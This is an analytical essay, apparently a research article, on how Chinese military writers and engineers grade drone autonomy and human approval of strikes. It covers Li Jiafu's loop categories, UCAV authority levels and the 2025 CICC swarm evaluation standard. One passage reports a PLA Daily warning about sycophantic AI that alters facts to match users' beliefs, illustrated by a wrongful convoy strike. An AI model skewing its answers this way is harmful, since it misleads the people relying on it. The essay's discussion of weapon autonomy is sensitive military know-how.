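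Huang also lists five "levels of control", which grade a person's authority over the drone rather than what the drone may do without orders. They range from only receiving the drone's images second-hand to controlling everything, including launch and recovery.

It would be simpler to write the rule for human authority next to the cobweb, for instance "attack 5, fires only with approval", than to add a sixth spoke for it. A spoke wouldn't work well because approval, veto and no control aren't stages in the maturity of a technology.

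### Fuzzy scores and stages of a task

Other Chinese engineers kept the single score and tried to improve how it was calculated. Yang and Zhang's 2009 fuzzy version of ALFUS has four factors. Wang and Liu summarise these as how much the environment changes, how fully the system completes its task, how stable its state is, and how much it interacts with people.

Fuzzy logic lets something belong partly to several categories. If the wind is picking up, the environment might count as 0.7 "fast-changing" and 0.3 "moderately changing". A small gust then shifts these numbers slightly, whereas a strict threshold would push the whole system into a different category. This is an improvement when measurements are vague, but it adds little for questions that usually have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a drone needs permission to fire. Fuzzy methods also usually need a weight for each factor, and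 a change in one factor can cancel out a change in another. Task completion is an odd measure of autonomy, since a skilled operator can also complete the task by remote control.

*Evaluation algorithm for autonomy level based on multi-attribute decision making* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) assessed an unmanned boat's autonomy level in its current situation as it navigated, so the grade could change during a mission. The aim was adjustable autonomy, in which the operator and the boat can share control differently as conditions change. A grade measured for an armed boat in harbour might then no longer apply at sea.

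Zou, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Systems Based on Task Models*, organise the evaluation around the stages of a task and propose measures for each stage. Their models are closed loops, in which the result of one round feeds into the next, as when a drone checks the damage and decides whether to attack again. The authors worked at an aviation simulation laboratory in Beijing and at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper's keywords include "kill chain", the military term for the sequence of finding a target, attacking it and assessing the result.

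For an armed system, this has an advantage over a web with one spoke for attack. Drone B's "attack 5" could cover choosing the target, aiming and releasing the weapon, and an evaluator who graded these stages separately could see which of them the drone does alone. The evaluator would still need to include approval as a stage, because neither the attack spoke nor measures of how well a drone finds, tracks and hits a target cover it. Zou and colleagues argue that their framework is better than earlier ones, but their support is qualitative analysis, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which different evaluators grade the same machines and compare results.

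## The three-category scale in China Military Science

In a 2018 article in *China Military Science*, a journal of the Academy of Military Science, Li Jiafu sorted drones into three categories by how a person controls them. One category makes human action a condition of any strike, whereas the engineers' scales measure what a machine can do and do not separately cover permission to fire. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a U.S. Air Force research centre, described Li's scale in an April 2025 report.

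| Li's category | What guides the drone | What a strike requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person, by remote control throughout | The person carries it out |
| Human on the loop | Preset instructions | A human must intervene |
| Human outside the loop | Its own understanding of the commander's intent | No human step specified |

As the institute describes it, the scale has no scores or weights. An officer can place most drones on it by asking what is guiding them, which is much quicker than drawing a cobweb or working through the ALFUS measures.

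Li regarded full remote control as the norm in 2018. A year earlier, Zhao had estimated that flight control had reached part of level 6 on the American scale, but that estimate described the best that technology could achieve rather than ordinary practice. Five years after Li, an article in PLA Daily (2023), the Chinese military's official newspaper, still described unmanned craft as low in both intelligence and autonomy.

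### One strike in two vocabularies

Li's labels look like the Western ones, but the middle label means something else. The table shows six ways an attack could go when a drone is sent to find a missile launcher hidden in a valley. The right-hand column applies Li's definitions to each.

| How the attack happens | Usual Western label | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| An operator steers the drone to the launcher and fires | In the loop | In the loop |
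| The drone flies a preset search, finds the launcher and waits for an operator to approve the shot | In the loop | On the loop |
| It flies the same search, then fires after 20 seconds unless an operator stops it | On the loop | None fits |
| It flies the same search and fires at once, and nobody can stop it | Out of the loop | None fits |
| It works out from the commander's aims that the launcher is the best target, then asks permission | In the loop | Unclear |
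| It works this out and fires without asking, and nobody can stop it | Out of the loop | Outside the loop |

In the second row, if nobody responds, the drone circles until its fuel runs low. Western writers would usually call this "in the loop", because a person approves the attack. Li calls it "on the loop", a term Western writers use for the third row, where the drone strikes if nobody responds. The second and third rows correspond to steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale.

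The drones in the third and fourth rows don't fit any category on Li's scale. Both follow preset instructions, as in the middle category, but neither needs a human to act before it fires. They don't belong in the last category either, since a drone can match vehicle shapes against a list without understanding a commander's intent. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode also fits neither category, and navies had such guns long before 2018.

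The gap exists because Li's categories combine what guides the drone with who triggers the strike, and these can vary independently. A commander can let a crude drone fire without approval but require approval for a sophisticated one. Three categories would be enough if the two always changed together, so that drones stopped needing approval only once they could interpret intent.

Li may have had a reasonable basis for the middle label. If the "loop" is control of the whole flight, a remote pilot is always part of it. Once the drone follows preset instructions, the person is above the loop and enters it only for the strike. Scharre and Horowitz avoid the problem by applying the terms to one function at a time.

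An American analyst who finds "on the loop" in an article that follows Li's usage could conclude that the author accepts strikes without human approval, when the author requires it. A Chinese officer used to Li's terms could assume that a weapon Americans describe as "on the loop" cannot strike until a person acts. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, for example, places China's diplomatic position closer to "on the loop" supervision than to human approval of every targeting decision. That contrast would make little sense in Li's vocabulary, where a human on the loop has to act before any strike.

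Other Chinese authors may not share Li's usage. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarises a PLA Daily article that calls "human-on-the-loop" the trend for commanding autonomous weapons. The article treats "human-in-the-loop" as an intermediate stage.

In Li's sense, the prediction is modest, since drones would fly themselves but still wait for a person's approval before striking. In the Western sense, it means people will move from approving strikes to supervising them. The wording slightly favours the Western sense, because Li's scale starts with the human in the loop, so on that scale it could hardly be an intermediate stage.

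A third usage describes types of war rather than individual weapons. In February 2020 an author in PLA Daily (2020) described "informatized" war, which depends on networks and information systems, as war with the human in the loop. "Intelligentized" war, which depends on AI, would have "data in the loop" (数据在回路中). The author wanted machines to do most of the gathering and recognising of information, with people assisting. This view is compatible with requiring a person to approve every shot.

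### A scale of systems or a forecast

The institute also reports a sequence that Hua Ji published in 2023: human-operated, human-machine coordinated, and machine-autonomous. Hua's terms avoid the confusion over loops, but they could describe either types of system or historical periods.

The sequence can be read as a scale of systems, in which case an air force could own all three kinds at once and a single drone could move between them during a flight. It can also be read as a forecast that armed forces will pass through the stages in order and largely leave the earlier ones behind. The forecast reading fits the way many PLA authors write about war. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes a debate about a coming shift from informatized to intelligentized warfare, which some expect to be revolutionary.

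Hua's order is more plausible as a forecast of how forces will conduct most of their operations than as a history of weapons. Land mines and automatic defensive guns came well before sophisticated teams of people and machines.

Chinese writers disagree about whether the last stage will arrive. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), another CNA study, examined 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020. A minority of the writers expected machines to eventually replace humans completely, because future war would be too fast and complex for people. Most expected humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but with only limited control of machines at the tactical level.

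The majority view doesn't fit neatly into any one of Hua's stages. A general could plan a campaign with an AI system while drones in a particular valley choose their own targets, which would put the headquarters in the second stage and the drones in the third. The PLA authors Iida discusses expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become the norm. That could make Hua's second stage the final one for headquarters, but it leaves open which stage the drones will reach.

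Many of the writers in the CNA sample, apparently influenced by Marxist and Maoist teaching, also held that people remain the decisive factor in war. One argument was that even advanced weapons need humans to invent, produce and manage them. Land mines need this too, so the argument doesn't assure that a person will approve a strike. In another PLA Daily article in the 2022 CNA newsletter, a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy described humans as integral to developing unmanned technology, planning operations and carrying them out, though only the last of these could include approving a particular shot.

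The sample is an imperfect guide to PLA opinion. Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", which probably favoured authors interested in the future over officers writing about drones already in service. Three quarters of the articles came from PLA-affiliated publishers, but even these do not necessarily express official policy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan took the differences of opinion as a sign that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare, which it would need before it could write a doctrine.

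Hua's middle stage does not specify who fires. In a coordinated team, a drone might find a ship for a pilot to attack, or the pilot might find the ship and send the drone to attack it. The 2023 article in PLA Daily called for drones to keep formation and avoid threats automatically, and to carry out orders from crewed craft "relatively autonomously" (相对自主地). The crew has chosen the target if it orders a drone to sink a particular ship, but the drone may have to choose if the order is to clear a stretch of sea.

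The paper argues for more autonomy on the practical grounds that drones would have to keep up with the crewed aircraft beside them, and that total dependence on the crew's control would be a handicap in a fast and uncertain fight. A pilot dodging missiles has little attention left for steering other aircraft, but might still have time to answer a single request to fire. The argument therefore supports automating flight better than it supports automating the decision to fire.

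The PLA has probably moved beyond theory in combining crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In June 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* judged that the air force had likely made significant progress. Combat units were helping to test the methods as early as 2024. Part of the evidence comes from a maintenance worker linked to a brigade at Wuhu, who claimed that the unit had supported tests of "coordinated penetration operations" with the J-20 fighter. The claim is informative about tactics, but not about whether the pilot approves each of the drone's shots, since such an operation could work either way.

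### Command by intervention

Under "command by intervention," machines handle most of the work, and the commander steps in when something needs to change rather than directing each action. How much power the commander keeps depends mainly on what happens if they do nothing.

A translation that mentions only "human intervention" can describe either of two arrangements. In Li's middle category, a strike cannot happen unless a human intervenes. Under command by intervention, in the ordinary sense of the words, the operation continues unless a human intervenes, and that could include its strikes.

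A commander who works this way still has to decide a good deal beforehand, such as the area, the permitted targets and when the attack must end. During the attack, the commander can stop it only if they learn about a strike early enough, have a working link and give an order that the drones will obey.

Large swarms make it hard to require more than this. DroneXL (2026) reported in January that a single PLA soldier had controlled more than 200 fixed-wing drones in work by the National University of Defense Technology. If an attack by 200 drones lasts ten minutes and the soldier must approve one strike per drone, the soldier has three seconds for each decision. If only 20 of the drones strike, the soldier has 30 seconds for each, which is enough to look at a picture but probably not to question it.

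The soldier could instead approve a whole group of targets in advance. This saves time, but the targets may scatter before the drones arrive.

According to DroneXL, the drones in the test could negotiate among themselves and switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles, while the human specified the effects to achieve. This resembles Li's last category, in which drones act on the commander's intent. The drones could also plan their own paths when the enemy jammed their links. Neither ability shows that the drones could decide whether to strike, because a drone can take the strike role or fly without a link without making that decision itself.

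The account came from a Chinese state television broadcast and reached DroneXL through two other news outlets. It is good evidence of what the PLA wanted people to see but weaker evidence of how the swarm would perform or what rules it would follow in a war.

A contributor to PLA Daily (May 2020) warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear (退出), in everything from tactical planning to strategic decisions. The contributor imagined a fully automated battlefield where AI systems quickly locked on to targets as different as missile silos and aircraft carriers, then designed the strikes. Each side would have less time to react and therefore more reason to attack first.

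In this scenario, humans could lose control without anyone deciding that they should. The contributor compared the competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems best for itself and both end up worse off. No major power would be willing to fall behind, so all of them would take risks with unreliable systems. Humans could keep the formal power to intervene while the time to use it shrank to almost nothing.

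### What the institute found about lethal autonomy

The institute's April 2025 report found little public evidence of PLA plans for drones that kill without approval. High-level strategy texts did not discuss autonomy, and the sources that did discuss it stressed non-lethal functions. The swarm research it found did not describe autonomous kinetic strikes, which use physical force rather than, say, jamming, but the PLA may classify such work.

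The possibility of secrecy greatly affects what anyone can conclude from a lack of open publications. A reader might start by putting the chance that the PLA has a research programme on autonomous strikes at 50 per cent. If such a programme would have an 80 per cent chance of leaving traces in open publications, finding none should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for a sensitive weapons programme, although nobody outside the PLA knows the real one.

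The absence of autonomy from the strategy texts is even weaker evidence. Their writers may have considered it too technical, or the PLA may not have settled its views, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan suggested. The emphasis on non-lethal functions also has an innocent technical explanation. A drone has to fly, navigate and recognise objects before anyone can usefully automate its attacks, and researchers can publish work on these abilities without revealing much about weapons.

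Research can also contribute to autonomous strikes without describing them. A paper on how 50 drones should divide 20 targets among themselves may not cover firing, yet it solves one of the harder problems in such an attack. Later removing a request for approval could be a small change to the software. In the table of attacks on the launcher, the second and fourth drones fly the same search.

The institute's findings are evidence against the claim that Chinese military writers openly call for killing without approval as a general policy. They provide much less evidence about what Chinese drones could do if commanders removed the approval step.

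Writers in the earlier CNA sample also worried that AI systems might be worse at telling civilians from soldiers, that people who fight through machines might become numb to killing, and that nobody would know whom to hold responsible. Responsibility is particularly hard to assign when many people have built and used a weapon and its autonomy can vary. Li's rule for the middle category would help with this, since at least one identifiable person would have acted before each strike.

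### The argument in 2026

Recent Chinese articles focus more on commanders than on the people who approve individual shots. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) describes the PLA Daily's repeated assurances that AI cannot replace commanders as a promise it may no longer be able to keep.

Even if the PLA keeps the promise, drones could fire without approval. In Li's last category, the commander still has a role because the drone acts on the commander's intent. For example, an officer could tell a swarm to protect a bridge until dawn and then leave it alone. The swarm would not have replaced the officer, even though the officer had not approved any particular strike.

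Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for wider military use of autonomous technologies and AI, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The site also describes two new articles in *China Military Science*, the journal that published Li's scale. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposes using algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time.

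The other article, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, proposes that humans and machines work together more closely on decisions, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans. In Hua's terms, Zhu leans towards the third stage and these scholars towards the second.

Zhu's proposal does not necessarily contradict Li's rule, though. "Real-time decisions" could mean sending fuel to a different unit, choosing which battery should engage an aircraft, or firing. An army could automate the first two and still require a human action before firing.

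Other authors emphasise speed. In their work on crewed and uncrewed teams, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), of PLA institutions, say that it is increasingly difficult "to rely solely on human thinking and physical strength" in intense, fast-moving operations. Because they say "solely", their claim does not rule out a person working with a machine's help. Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, report an expert prediction that "发现即摧毁" ("detection means destruction") will become normal in war.

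Taken literally, that phrase leaves no time for approval. It could also mean only that the attack follows detection very quickly, and an operator already watching the target might manage that even with an approval step. The prediction is about warfare in general, and the paper's examples include Swedish, European and American systems, so it isn't a statement of how the PLA intends to use its own drones.

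An October 2026 article in PLA Daily on the development of military AI opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often "against the commander's will" (违反指挥官的意志). Engels was writing about tactics, not about weapons acting against orders, but the quotation still fits poorly with the newspaper's assurances that commanders will stay in charge. Li's 2018 requirement that a human intervene before a strike is more specific about firing than any of these 2026 statements.

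Another recent warning in PLA Daily raises the question of how much that requirement would achieve. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. Sharkey's concern about approval was that people trust a computer too readily. A sycophantic system makes this worse because it has already skewed its answer towards what the person believes.

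Suppose a commander is convinced that a convoy is carrying missiles. The commander's questions reflect this belief and lead the AI system to describe ambiguous shapes under tarpaulins as launch tubes. An operator agrees with the description and approves the strike. The drone has waited for a human, as Li's middle category requires, but the operator has had no independent chance to notice that the convoy might be carrying pipes.

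## Autonomy grades for unmanned air combat

In air combat, an operator may have only seconds to approve a shot. If a drone identifies an enemy fighter 30 kilometres ahead and the two fly straight towards each other at 300 metres per second each, they will meet in 50 seconds. If sending the drone's picture and the operator's reply over a satellite link takes two seconds in total, the aircraft get 1.2 kilometres closer, not counting the time the operator needs to decide.

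*A review of autonomous maneuver decision methods for unmanned combat aerial vehicle* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares ways for a combat drone to choose its manoeuvres. One method, the differential game, treats the fight as a mathematical contest and solves for each side's best moves. It is easy to interpret, but it takes too much computation to keep up with decisions in flight and suits only simple fights. Other software has done well in simulation. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022) reports that an AI beat a human pilot in all five dogfights of a virtual trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

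The enemy may also jam the link. According to Penney and colleagues, a remotely piloted drone that loses contact follows a fixed procedure, such as flying a triangular pattern until its fuel runs low and then going home. This works where nobody is shooting at the drone, but a drone doing this near enemy fighters would be an easy target. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Review of Autonomous Decision-Making and Planning Techniques for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2024) that in such contested conditions a drone's own intelligence has become the main limit on how well it fights.

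These pressures don't affect every part of a flight equally. On the way to the fight, the operator has plenty of time and the drone mostly needs a good autopilot. Manoeuvring against an enemy leaves no time for instructions from the ground. Firing is a single act that an operator can approve with one word. One grade for the whole flight has to either describe one phase and ignore the others or average them.

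The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) reports that two fighter-like drones fired air-to-air missiles in late 2025, but it treats fully autonomous air combat as still to come.

### The engineer's view and the combatant's view

Three engineers at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs Chinese fighters, have recommended that China build its own framework for grading the autonomy of drones in air combat. They said it should consider each phase of combat and the differing perspectives of "engineers" (工程师) and "combatants" (作战人员). *Overview of Development of Autonomous Evaluation Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Liu, Dou and Wang, 2024) also reviews foreign methods from different periods.

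Engineers and pilots need different information about the same aircraft. If a drone can follow an enemy only through gentle turns, an engineer wants to know whether the cause is the radar, the software or a shortage of training data, while a pilot flying beside the drone wants to know what it will do when the enemy turns hard.

The paper's abstract calls for a framework but sets out no grades, for weapon release or anything else. It does not mention human approval. The institute published the paper in its own journal, which suggests that fighter designers take the subject seriously but not that the air force has adopted the idea.

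An American framework had combined the same two views two years earlier. Penney and colleagues proposed it in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, written for the Mitchell Institute, a research organisation that promotes air power. They wanted the U.S. Air Force to adopt it so that pilots and engineers could agree on what to build, but they did not intend it as a formal standard.

Their "Warfighter View" divides a drone's work according to how combat pilots think and gives each part its own level from 1 to 5. The "Engineer View" breaks each part down into the functions, technology and data the drone needs to reach that level. The table shows their example of a "missile truck", a drone that carries extra missiles for a crewed fighter.

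| Category | What it covers | Level for a missile truck |
|---|---|---|
| Core: Aviate | Controlling the aircraft from take-off to landing | 3 to 5 |
| Core: Navigate | Planning routes, keeping formation, avoiding collisions | 3 to 5 |
| Mission | Running sensors, choosing tactics, releasing weapons | 1 to 3 |
| Teaming | Sharing data and coordinating with other aircraft | At least 2 |

At the lowest Mission level, the unmanned aircraft carries the weapons, and the pilot in the lead aircraft chooses the weapon, the target and when to fire. The unmanned aircraft can still fly itself very well. The American ACL scale would have to combine this low mission autonomy and high flight autonomy into one number.

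Levels 1 to 3 are low, partial and full automation, in which the drone follows fixed rules. Level 4 is "semi-autonomous" and level 5 is "autonomous". Penney and colleagues place the most important threshold between levels 3 and 4, where most of the decision-making passes from the human to the machine.

The paper illustrates the difference between levels 3 and 4 with an intercept in which a drone flies off to one side of an enemy aircraft to gain room, then curves in behind it. If the enemy turns towards the drone, a level 3 drone's programmed turn may no longer fit. The drone then flies straight on, which gives the enemy a chance to attack. A level 4 drone would start its turn earlier, climb or dive to gain room, or try another tactic.

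This flexibility makes a level 4 drone harder to predict than a level 3 drone, which always responds to the same input in the same way. A level 5 drone can also handle surprises, such as a lost engine or a threat it can't identify. Even then, it can offer the pilot a prepared plan to approve or adjust.

Penney and colleagues think a level 4 navigation system might take less time to build than a level 3 one, because engineers can train it instead of writing a rule for every situation. If so, a programme with a tight schedule might choose the level 4 system even though it is less predictable.

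### Consent outside the scale

The American framework doesn't grade weapon release separately. It puts weapon release in the Mission category, along with sensors and tactics, so a drone could reach a high Mission level by searching well and still leave all firing to the pilot. A drone on either side of the threshold between levels 3 and 4 could fire with or without approval.

Penney and colleagues instead cover approval with a general statement that humans "will verify and exercise consent to any weapons employment". They attach no level to this, so it apparently applies to every level. Yet their example of high Teaming autonomy is a "smart wingman" that "takes its own shots". The two statements are compatible if the pilot first consents to an attack and the drone then chooses when to fire, but they conflict if the drone fires without that consent. They do not explain which they mean, and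 they leave the ethics of autonomous weapons outside the paper's scope.

They also describe the human as "on the loop", although the human must consent to any use of weapons. This use of the label is closer to Li Jiafu's than to the usual Western one.

### Did the Chinese engineers borrow the idea?

The two perspectives in the Shenyang paper probably come from the Mitchell Institute paper, although the Shenyang abstract does not name the institute or give any source for them. The Shenyang paper reviews foreign frameworks, appeared two years after the American one, and puts the names of both perspectives in quotation marks, as writers often do with borrowed terms.

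The idea was also available in Chinese. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Deptula, Penney and Olsen, 2022), a magazine article with the same title, presented the framework to air force readers. A journal of Taiwan's defence ministry published a translation in August 2022, and its introduction uses the same Chinese terms for "engineer" and "warfighter" as the Shenyang abstract, in traditional characters. But both terms are ordinary translations, and engineers who read English didn't need the Chinese version, so the shared wording adds little to the case.

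The Shenyang proposal puts more emphasis on the phases of combat than Penney and colleagues do. They recognise that a drone may switch features on and off during a mission, but organise their levels by function. Grading every function in every phase would give a fuller picture but would require many more grades. Five phases and the four rows of the missile-truck table would make 20. Zou and colleagues, who evaluate autonomy by stages of a task, face the same trade-off between detail and ease of comparison.

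### Changing the level during a flight

Chinese engineers had linked a drone's autonomy level to the phases of combat long before the Shenyang review. *Management of UCAV's autonomous control level based on process* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) proposed changing the level of an unmanned combat air vehicle (UCAV) as the mission went on. The team worked at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, another designer of fighters.

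The paper's English title refers to an "autonomous control level", which sounds like a measure of ability, but its Chinese title refers to 控制权限, or "control authority". 权限 is also the ordinary word for the permissions on a computer account. A drone's permissions can change between take-off and its first shot, although its abilities usually don't.

The method's two main inputs are the stage of combat and the health of the aircraft. Zhang and colleagues first built a model that divides control authority, then a second that manages this authority as combat unfolds. A set procedure calculates and adjusts the level. In simulation, they found that the method made good use of the drone's autonomy and reduced the ground crew's workload.

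The abstract does not specify the number of levels, the exact rule for moving between them, or who may order a change. The terms "dynamic" management and a calculated level suggest that software calculates the level, but an operator might still have to confirm it. The abstract does not separately mention weapon release or human approval.

The table shows how such a method could work in an invented sortie, with a healthy drone on its way to intercept an enemy plane. The principle that the combat stage and the drone's health determine its authority comes from Zhang and colleagues, but the stages, times and permissions are illustrative.

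| Stage | Time | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | 40 minutes | Fly and change its route, then report the change |
| Search | 20 minutes | Point its radar and suggest contacts to investigate |
| Identification | 1 minute | Propose that a contact is hostile, for the operator to confirm |
| Intercept | 50 seconds | Manoeuvre without asking |
| Weapon release | 10 seconds | Fire only if the operator agrees |

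The drone's autonomy is high in transit, lower during identification, high again in the intercept and low when it fires. On Sheridan's scale, the drone is at about step 7 while it manoeuvres and at step 5 when it fires.

By these times, an operator who no longer steers the drone saves most of an hour of work, while removing the final approval would save only another ten seconds. Those seconds would matter more if one operator had to respond to several drones at once.

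### When the aircraft is damaged or cut off

Aircraft health is a complicated input. If a drone's radar develops a fault just before weapon release, the drone identifies the target less reliably, which is a reason to give it less authority and the operator more.

A broken radio is also a fault, but giving the operator more authority wouldn't help because the drone can't reach the operator. If losing the link automatically gives the drone more authority over everything, including its weapons, an enemy can remove human approval by jamming the link.

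Designers can avoid this by setting the permissions separately. When the link is lost, the drone could get more freedom to choose its route and dodge missiles, while its permission to fire stays the same. It would lose some chances to shoot, which a commander might find unacceptable in a fight with enemy fighters, but it would be more likely to survive than a drone that can only fly in a triangle.

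Who or what can change the autonomy level matters as much as the level itself. If only a commander can lift the requirement for approval, the drone can fire alone only after a person has decided to let it. If software can lift the requirement in response to a fault or a new combat stage, the drone needs approval only as long as the software's rules require it. An observer who knew that the drone began its flight in "approval required" mode would not know whether it was still in that mode later in the flight.

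### Five grades from an air force university

Yan and Liu (2023), both at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, graded the autonomy of ground-attack drones in *Combination weighting based cloud model evaluation of autonomous capability of ground-attack UAV*. They criticized earlier scales, including ACL, for following the development of technology and paying too little attention to whether a drone could carry out its mission.

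| Grade | Score | Task | Planning and decisions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | One aircraft, simple plan | Follows a preprogrammed plan | Attacks alone |
| II | 25–50 | One aircraft, complex plan | Adapts the plan to flight conditions | Attacks alone and assesses the damage |
| III | 50–75 | One aircraft, planning in real time | Replans its route | Avoids some threats in time |
| IV | 75–90 | Several aircraft cooperate | Lead aircraft assigns tactical decisions | Aircraft assist each other's attacks |
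| V | 90–100 | Fully autonomous swarm | Swarm makes strategic decisions | Swarm attacks together |

The scale also describes sensing, safety management and learning at each grade. Citing Chen and colleagues' nine-level study, Yan and Liu regard grades I to III as the abilities of existing single drones. They regard grades IV and V as a reasonable vision of the future. Like ACL, the scale ranks groups above any single aircraft.

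Drones attack even at grade I, so the ability to use weapons is not a sign of high autonomy in this classification. The attack column describes how drones attack but has no separate grade for weapon release, and no grade requires a human to approve the shot.

Yan and Liu write that humans keep the final power of decision (最终决策权仍归人所有) even at the highest level, "full autonomy". They justify this by arguing that value judgement is the core of human intelligence, and that a machine can imitate human behaviour within certain rules but can't develop human thought and imagination. Their diagram of a drone's decision-making accordingly includes human decisions and a step for confirming permission (权限确认).

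This is one of the clearest statements about human control in the Chinese engineering papers, but it doesn't specify which decision is final. It could mean the decision to fire each shot, or only the decision to launch a swarm and the power to recall it, in which case the swarm might choose all its targets without approval. The second meaning is easier to reconcile with the grade V entry, where the swarm makes strategic decisions.

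### How a drone gets its score

Yan and Liu grade a drone by scoring 19 abilities and combining the weighted scores. One set of weights comes from experts, who compare the abilities in pairs. The other comes from data on the drones, with larger weights for abilities that vary more between them. Yan and Liu then use a method from game theory to find a compromise between the two sets.

Fifteen experts then score the drone. Because experts disagree, Yan and Liu use a "cloud model", which represents each grade as a spread of scores around a central value. They give the drone the grade whose spread most closely matches that of its own scores. Their three test drones had central scores of 63.0, 31.8 and 18.9, which put them in grades III, II and I. Two other methods gave the same grades, but drones with scores this far apart are easy to grade.

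Under these weights, a drone could lose all ability to make tactical decisions and still keep its autonomy grade. Tactical decision-making counts for only 3.1 per cent of the total, while the ability to attack ground targets counts for 7.9 per cent. If the best drone's score for tactical decisions fell from 63 to zero, its total would drop only to about 61, well inside grade III.

Adding a drone to the comparison could also change the others' scores, because the weights depend partly on how the drones differ. This matters because Yan and Liu suggest that their evaluation could help people decide how to adjust a drone's autonomy during complex missions. They also propose a quick version for emergencies that uses six abilities. A commander who used it this way would be giving a drone freedom to act based on a score that hardly reflects tactical judgement.

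### Other Chinese proposals

Much of the other Chinese work that Yan and Liu cite differs from theirs mainly in the mathematics. Yin Wenqiang used expert comparisons in 2021, and Feng Yuxuan and colleagues published two methods for ground-attack drones the same year, one using a neural network and the other measuring how closely sets of data resemble each other. Yan and Liu's objections, none of which concerns who approves a strike, are that expert comparisons are too subjective, that neural networks need a lot of data and are hard to explain, and that the resemblance method blurs the differences between grades.

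In a broader 2023 review, Chang and colleagues trace how the meaning of drone autonomy has changed and compare Chinese and foreign methods by what each evaluates and why. In the abstract, they observe that there is "less and less human involvement in the military" but propose neither a grade for weapon release nor a rule on approving it.

Liu and Shao (2024), also from the Air Force Engineering University, distinguish a drone's autonomy and autonomous ability from its ability to fight autonomously and from its effectiveness in doing so. Their paper, *A Review on UAV Autonomous Combat Effectiveness Evaluation Techniques*, defines evaluating effectiveness as measuring whether a drone can use its autonomous abilities to complete a mission under particular combat conditions.

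A score for effectiveness is closer to what a commander needs than a general autonomy grade, but it can penalize a drone for waiting for human approval. For example, two identical drones might meet the same enemy fighter. One fires at once and hits, while the other waits eight seconds for permission and the fighter escapes. The second drone would score lower even though it followed its commander's orders.

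## The 2025 command-and-control society standard for groups of unmanned systems

On 29 September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, issued T/CICC 02007-2025, a standard for scoring how effectively a group of unmanned systems works together. It is the evaluation part of the series *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), which also covers terminology, architecture, situational awareness, decision-making, planning, motion control and testing. It is a voluntary group standard, but a buyer could write it into a contract.

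The evaluation standard lists eleven drafting organisations, none of them a PLA unit. They include Southeast University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, several technology firms and Zhuhai Ziyan, whose drones include armed models.

The series covers both military and civil use. For the testing part, CICC relied on civil drone standards for matters such as vibration, and an agricultural company was among the drafters. But the evaluation part refers to enemies, battlefields and combat readiness, so it is evidently meant for military users too.

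### What the evaluators measure

CICC divides a mission into four stages: situational awareness, decision-making, planning and motion control. Each stage has three capabilities, and each capability has two to five indicators, for a total of 39.

Suppose a commander orders 20 drones to find missile launchers along a coast. For awareness, evaluators measure, for example, the share of launchers the drones detect. For decision-making, they measure how completely the software breaks the order into subtasks, how quickly it assigns them, and how well it responds when something goes wrong. For planning, they measure the length and smoothness of the routes, the distance from obstacles, and conflicts between drones.

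Motion control covers how closely each drone follows its route and how well the group withstands damage. For instance, if 5 of 20 equally useful drones fail and the other 15 keep working, the group scores 0.75 for fault tolerance.

A lone drone has no place on this scale, because even the lowest grade describes several machines working on one task.

### How the weights work

Evaluators convert the results to a scale from 0 to 1, give each indicator a weight and add up the weighted results. The weights are based on both test data and expert opinion.

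The data enter through entropy, which here measures how evenly the results are spread across the groups under test. If there are K groups, and v_k is group k's result on one indicator, the calculation is:

h_k = v_k / (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K)

e = −(1 / ln K) × Σ h_k ln h_k

u = (1 − e) / Σ (1 − e)

Here h_k is group k's share of the total, e is the entropy and u is the indicator's entropy weight. The sum in the second line runs over the groups, and the sum in the third runs over all the indicators. If every group gets the same result, e is 1 and the weight is 0, and the weight rises as the results differ more.

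Experts then rank the indicators within each capability, from the most important to the least. Evaluators compare each indicator with the next one down:

r_j = u_j / u_(j+1) if u_j is at least as large as u_(j+1); otherwise r_j = 1

The last of the M indicators in the ranking gets the weight

f_M = 1 / (1 + Σ r_j × r_(j+1) × … × r_(M−1)), with j running from 1 to M − 1,

and the others follow from f_j = r_j × f_(j+1). The experts therefore decide the order and the data decide the size of the gaps. The same steps give each capability a weight, and an indicator's final weight is its weight within the capability multiplied by the capability's own weight.

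"Situation understanding" is the easiest capability to work through because it has only two indicators: threat assessment and recognition of the enemy's intent. The table gives invented results for three groups of drones.

| | Threat assessment | Intent recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
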